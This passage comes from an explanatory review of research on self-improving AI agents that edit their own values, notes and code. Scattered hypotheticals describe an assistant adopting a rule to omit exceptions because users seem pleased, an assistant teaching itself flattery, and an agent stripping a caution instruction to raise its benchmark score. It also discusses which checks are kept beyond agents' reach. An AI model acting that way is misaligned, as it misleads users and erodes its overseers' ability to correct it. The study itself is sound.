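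The audit also limited each answer to 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which may have counted against versions that wrote longer answers, as GPT-5.1's later ones did. It provides little evidence about the Claude models' revisions because they made so few. Their six later comparisons split evenly, with two for the new version, two for the old and two undecided. Stopping early kept these models from making many bad edits, but it does not show that they had found good prompts.

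Stroganov calls the study exploratory, since he did only three runs of each kind and didn't test the prompts on an outside benchmark. The companies may also give their models hidden instructions, and his results would include the effects of those. He discloses that Claude helped write the paper, in which the Claude models come out well. He has released the runs and the code, so others can repeat the work.

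### Fixed and self-edited values in a coding agent

Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, came closer to the harder test because they gave an agent values it had not chosen. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, wrote a program to solve a task and improved it over 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes each. Its only memory between sessions was its saved work.

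At the start of every session, the agent read a file that contained a short list of values, some safety rules, a pointer to the task and an instruction to choose the one change to its program that would most advance the values. The researchers took the values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who sorts what people care about into four broad types: openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence. For openness to change, the instruction was to prefer "the bold transformation" to a small, safe tweak, and for conservation it was to reuse proven approaches. One control file contained a statement that the agent had no values, and another contained irrelevant text of about the same length.

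The researchers compared fixed and self-edited values on a programming-contest problem from ALE-Bench about fishing with a net, in which the program has two seconds to draw a good polygon. They restored the agent's original values before every session in one set of runs, and let the agent rewrite its values and keep the changes in the other. The scores below are averages over ten runs.

| Starting values | Score with fixed values | Score with self-edited values | Difference |
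|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 | −14,685 |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 | −11,346 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 | +2,155 |
| Irrelevant text | 549,616 | 542,313 | −7,303 |
| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 | −5,945 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 | +25,307 |

Self-editing narrowed the gap between the best and worst averages from 60,383 to 20,391, about a third of its original size. Only the fall for openness and the rise for conservation were statistically significant, and the rise is borderline for a set of six comparisons. In a preliminary reading, the researchers found that most of the edited statements had become highly specific to the task and that they tended to grow to several times their original length.

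The scores may have moved closer together because the agents' values converged, with the cautious agents becoming bolder and the bold ones more cautious. Or the agents may have kept their values but added so much advice about polygons that those values no longer made much difference. The original lines may also have lost influence because they were now a small part of a long file.

Another of the group's experiments shows that a change in score reveals little about values. The researchers rewrote the openness statement as a set of strict rules with the same priorities, and the average score fell by 12,268, almost as much as when the agents edited the statement themselves. The rules were also longer, at 175 words instead of 133, so the length may have caused the drop.

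Values can also change without much effect on the score. The agent's values had a large effect on the results when it wrote a whole program to play the number game 2048. But the differences in results between values shrank by more than half when the researchers kept the program's search engine fixed and let the agent adjust only the settings. Under those conditions, an agent that went from cautious to bold might score about the same as before.

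The agents' choices would be better evidence. When their values were fixed, every openness agent ended up with a program that could search freely for good shapes, and every conservation agent kept to a method that works column by column. Researchers could check which method the conservation agents preferred after editing their values. They could also give an edited statement to a fresh agent with a different task, where advice about polygons would be useless and only the remaining values could make a difference. Liang and colleagues did not test the statements on other tasks.

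They warn that a higher score doesn't make a set of values ethically better. A hospital that tells an agent to be cautious with its prescription software would not want the agent to remove that instruction, even if doing so raised the agent's benchmark score by 5%.

### Losing information and changing values

An agent whose self-edited file keeps growing has to either rewrite the file from time to time or only add and amend items. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes what can go wrong with rewriting. An agent working on AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates everyday apps such as email, kept notes on what it had learned, and a language model rewrote the notes in full at every step.

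| | Length of the notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Without notes | – | 63.7% |
| Step 60 | 18,282 tokens | 66.7% |
| Step 61 | 122 tokens | 57.1% |

Zhang and colleagues describe a language model that was rewriting an agent's notes and, in one step, cut them to less than 1% of their length. The agent then did worse than it would have without any notes. They call this context collapse. This is a single case, but they think the risk exists whenever a language model rewrites a long text from beginning to end.

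The ACE method breaks a language model's notes to itself into short items. The same model does the tasks, then draws lessons from the results, then turns the lessons into new items or corrections. An ordinary program merges these into the notes, so the model doesn't have to reproduce the whole text. Each item has a record of how often it has helped or harmed. On agent tasks, ACE did 10.6% better on average than rival methods. The researchers' tests indicate that the itemised edits account for part of the gain, though ACE also differs from those methods in other ways, such as drawing lessons in a separate step.

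The collapse destroyed information but left the agent's goal unchanged. At step 61 the agent was still trying to complete its tasks, as it had been at step 60, but it had lost most of what it knew about how to do so. The collapse may therefore seem to support more than it does the claim that small edits preserve continuity of values and wholesale rewriting breaks it. Sonnet, by contrast, cut 97% of its first prompt but kept a clear order of priority, with truth above performance, and in its own tests the eight-word version worked as well as the 50-word version before it.

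The example of the assistant shows how to tell the two kinds of loss apart. Suppose a full rewrite deletes the assistant's note about the nine exceptions to the visa rule, making its answers incomplete. If the user restores the note, the assistant will mention the exceptions again, because line 1 still requires it to say only what a source supports.

Suppose instead that the assistant deletes nothing and adds one item: "Readers prefer answers without exceptions, so leave them out." It will omit the exceptions even when it has the note, because it now has a new standard, which conflicts with line 1. A user can therefore test a rewrite by restoring any lost information and seeing whether the old conduct returns. If it does, the assistant had lost only information, and if it doesn't, the assistant's standards have probably changed.

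ACE's itemised edits protect against the first kind of loss but not the second, and its records of help and harm could make the second worse. If the assistant counts an item as helpful whenever a user seems pleased, the item about leaving out exceptions will build up a very good record. A program can check the results of AppWorld tasks, which limits this danger, but many of the things people ask an assistant to do can't be checked this way.

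Lost information can also change the assistant's values later. For example, if a rewrite drops the reason for the 200-word limit, the assistant may come to defend the limit for its own sake.

### What stays outside the agent's reach

None of these agents could change everything about itself. Designers of self-modifying systems usually put the most important tests where the agent can't edit them.

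The 2025 paper *Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a coding agent that edits its own program. It takes its name from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but tests its changes instead of proving that they will help. The system keeps an archive of agents, chooses some of them as parents, lets each parent modify a copy of its own code, and scores the results on programming tasks. An agent can rewrite the way it reads and edits files, but not the procedures that maintain the archive and choose the parents, which are "fixed and not modifiable by the DGM". The paper leaves making these procedures modifiable to future work.

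Ren, Rong and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, went further in removing outside tests in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026). In each generation, their agent proposes several improvements to its code and tries each one in a separate copy. A language model compares the copies, decides which changes fit together, and combines them in a single new version, without using task scores. On 60 software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, which the researchers used only to measure the results, the agent improved from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which does use task scores, reached 86.7%.

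"Evaluation-free" means only that the method doesn't use task scores. The language model still judges whether changes are redundant, incomplete or too complicated, and nobody retrains it, so whatever preferences it has about code stay fixed. Fixed checks also test whether the new program compiles, loads, and can run and use its tools. If the combined version fails, the agent keeps the old one. When the researchers stopped filtering with such checks, performance collapsed.

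These checks let a coding agent change itself in any way, provided that it still works. That is enough here because an agent that still works after a competent model has tried to improve it is likely to be better at coding. It would not be enough for values, because an assistant that had taught itself to flatter its users would still compile and run.

| Design | What the agent can change | What stays out of its reach |
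|---|---|---|
| Stroganov's loop | Its whole system prompt | The trained model, the instructions for each mode, the tools |
| Liang and colleagues, self-edited runs | Its values, program, tools and notes | The trained model, the safety rules, the task and the final scoring |
| ACE | The items in its notes | The program that merges the items |
| *Darwin Gödel Machine* | Its own code | The archive, the choice of parents and the scoring |
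| Ren and colleagues | Its own code | The trained model and the validity checks |

Neurath's sailors could repair any plank of their boat, but the agents cannot correct a bad test in the last column. Only the people who designed the test can do that.

### Has any AI system revised its own criteria?

The table is consistent with the findings of Koch, who found no uncontroversial example of an AI system that revises the criterion it uses to judge its own changes. He cites the Darwin Gödel Machine as a system that makes deep changes to its own code while people specify the selection criteria.

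A newer system, described in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), is harder to classify. It lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents they evaluate. For example, some agents write scientific papers and others review them. The system works in periods, and the same reviewer grades all the writers throughout each period. At the end, a rival replaces the reviewer if the rival's judgments better match a fixed set of decisions to accept or reject real papers. The system then deletes the old reviewer's grades, because grades from two reviewers don't measure the same thing. Pu and colleagues had warned about treating such grades as comparable.

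The fixed set of decisions limits how much damage a bad replacement can do. Let Q be a reviewer's true score on the set, and suppose the system's estimate of each reviewer's score is off by at most η. If the system picks the reviewer with the highest estimate, then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

If the estimates are accurate to within 2 percentage points, a new reviewer can be at most 4 points worse than the old one. The developers can also compare the tenth reviewer directly with the first, since both face the same decisions. Gandhi could not make this kind of comparison, because the pills changed the only measure he was using.

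The method seems to work. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of programming tasks, Iacob and colleagues added an evolving code reviewer to the benchmark's tests. The resulting agent solved 82.1% of new tasks, compared with 75.0% for a similar system whose evaluation stayed fixed. A panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers by the evolved writers, up from 21.8%, though that figure depends on how good the panel is.

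If we count the writers and reviewers as one system, it seems to belong to Koch's fourth regime, because it replaces the reviewers it uses to judge its changes. Koch would probably reply that the fixed set of decisions is the real criterion, since he excludes cases that a higher criterion governs from outside. But he also holds that every verdict needs some fixed background, so if having one were enough to exclude a case, no person or machine could belong to the fourth regime.

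It is more reasonable to ask whether the background could itself be revised later. In people it often can. For example, a woman may judge her loyalty by her honesty this year and reconsider her honesty the next. In the Red Queen system, the agents cannot change the decisions on real papers in any period, so Koch can fairly say that the system revises its evaluators but not its final standard.

Evolved reviewers can be too lenient toward papers written by AI. To correct for this, the system collects the machine-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted, and gives later reviewers credit for rejecting them. The test for new reviewers therefore changes with what the system has produced, but the designers wrote the rule for changing it, and that rule assumes the collected papers deserved rejection. If some of them were good, the system will come to favor reviewers that reject good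 papers, and it has no way to check that assumption.

The self-editing agents of Liang and colleagues may be better candidates for a change of criterion. The instructions in their file were to choose changes according to their values. The runs with fixed values showed that the values affected what the agents built, and in the other runs the agents rewrote those values. But the agents could also see how well their programs scored in practice, and their edits turned the values into advice on the task. Their criterion may have been a high score all along, and the edits may have changed only their strategy for getting one. On Koch's scheme, that would be a structural change and not a change of criterion.

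Stroganov's models had no score to optimize and had to decide for themselves what "better" meant. They revised a text about their values, but they may never have judged by that text, because giving the judge the old prompt seldom changed its verdict. The experiment may therefore not show models revising their own standards, even though it looks like the clearest case.

Koch's claim therefore stands for now, though partly because "uncontroversial" is a strict standard. A fairly small experiment could test it. Researchers would give an agent's original value statement to one fresh copy of the same model and the agent's final version to another. Both copies would see the same proposed changes, without scores, and choose which to accept. The researchers would repeat this often enough to rule out chance, and include a reworded version of the original statement to account for the effects of wording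 alone. If the copies with the edited statement consistently accepted different changes from the others, the agent would have revised a criterion it really uses to make decisions.
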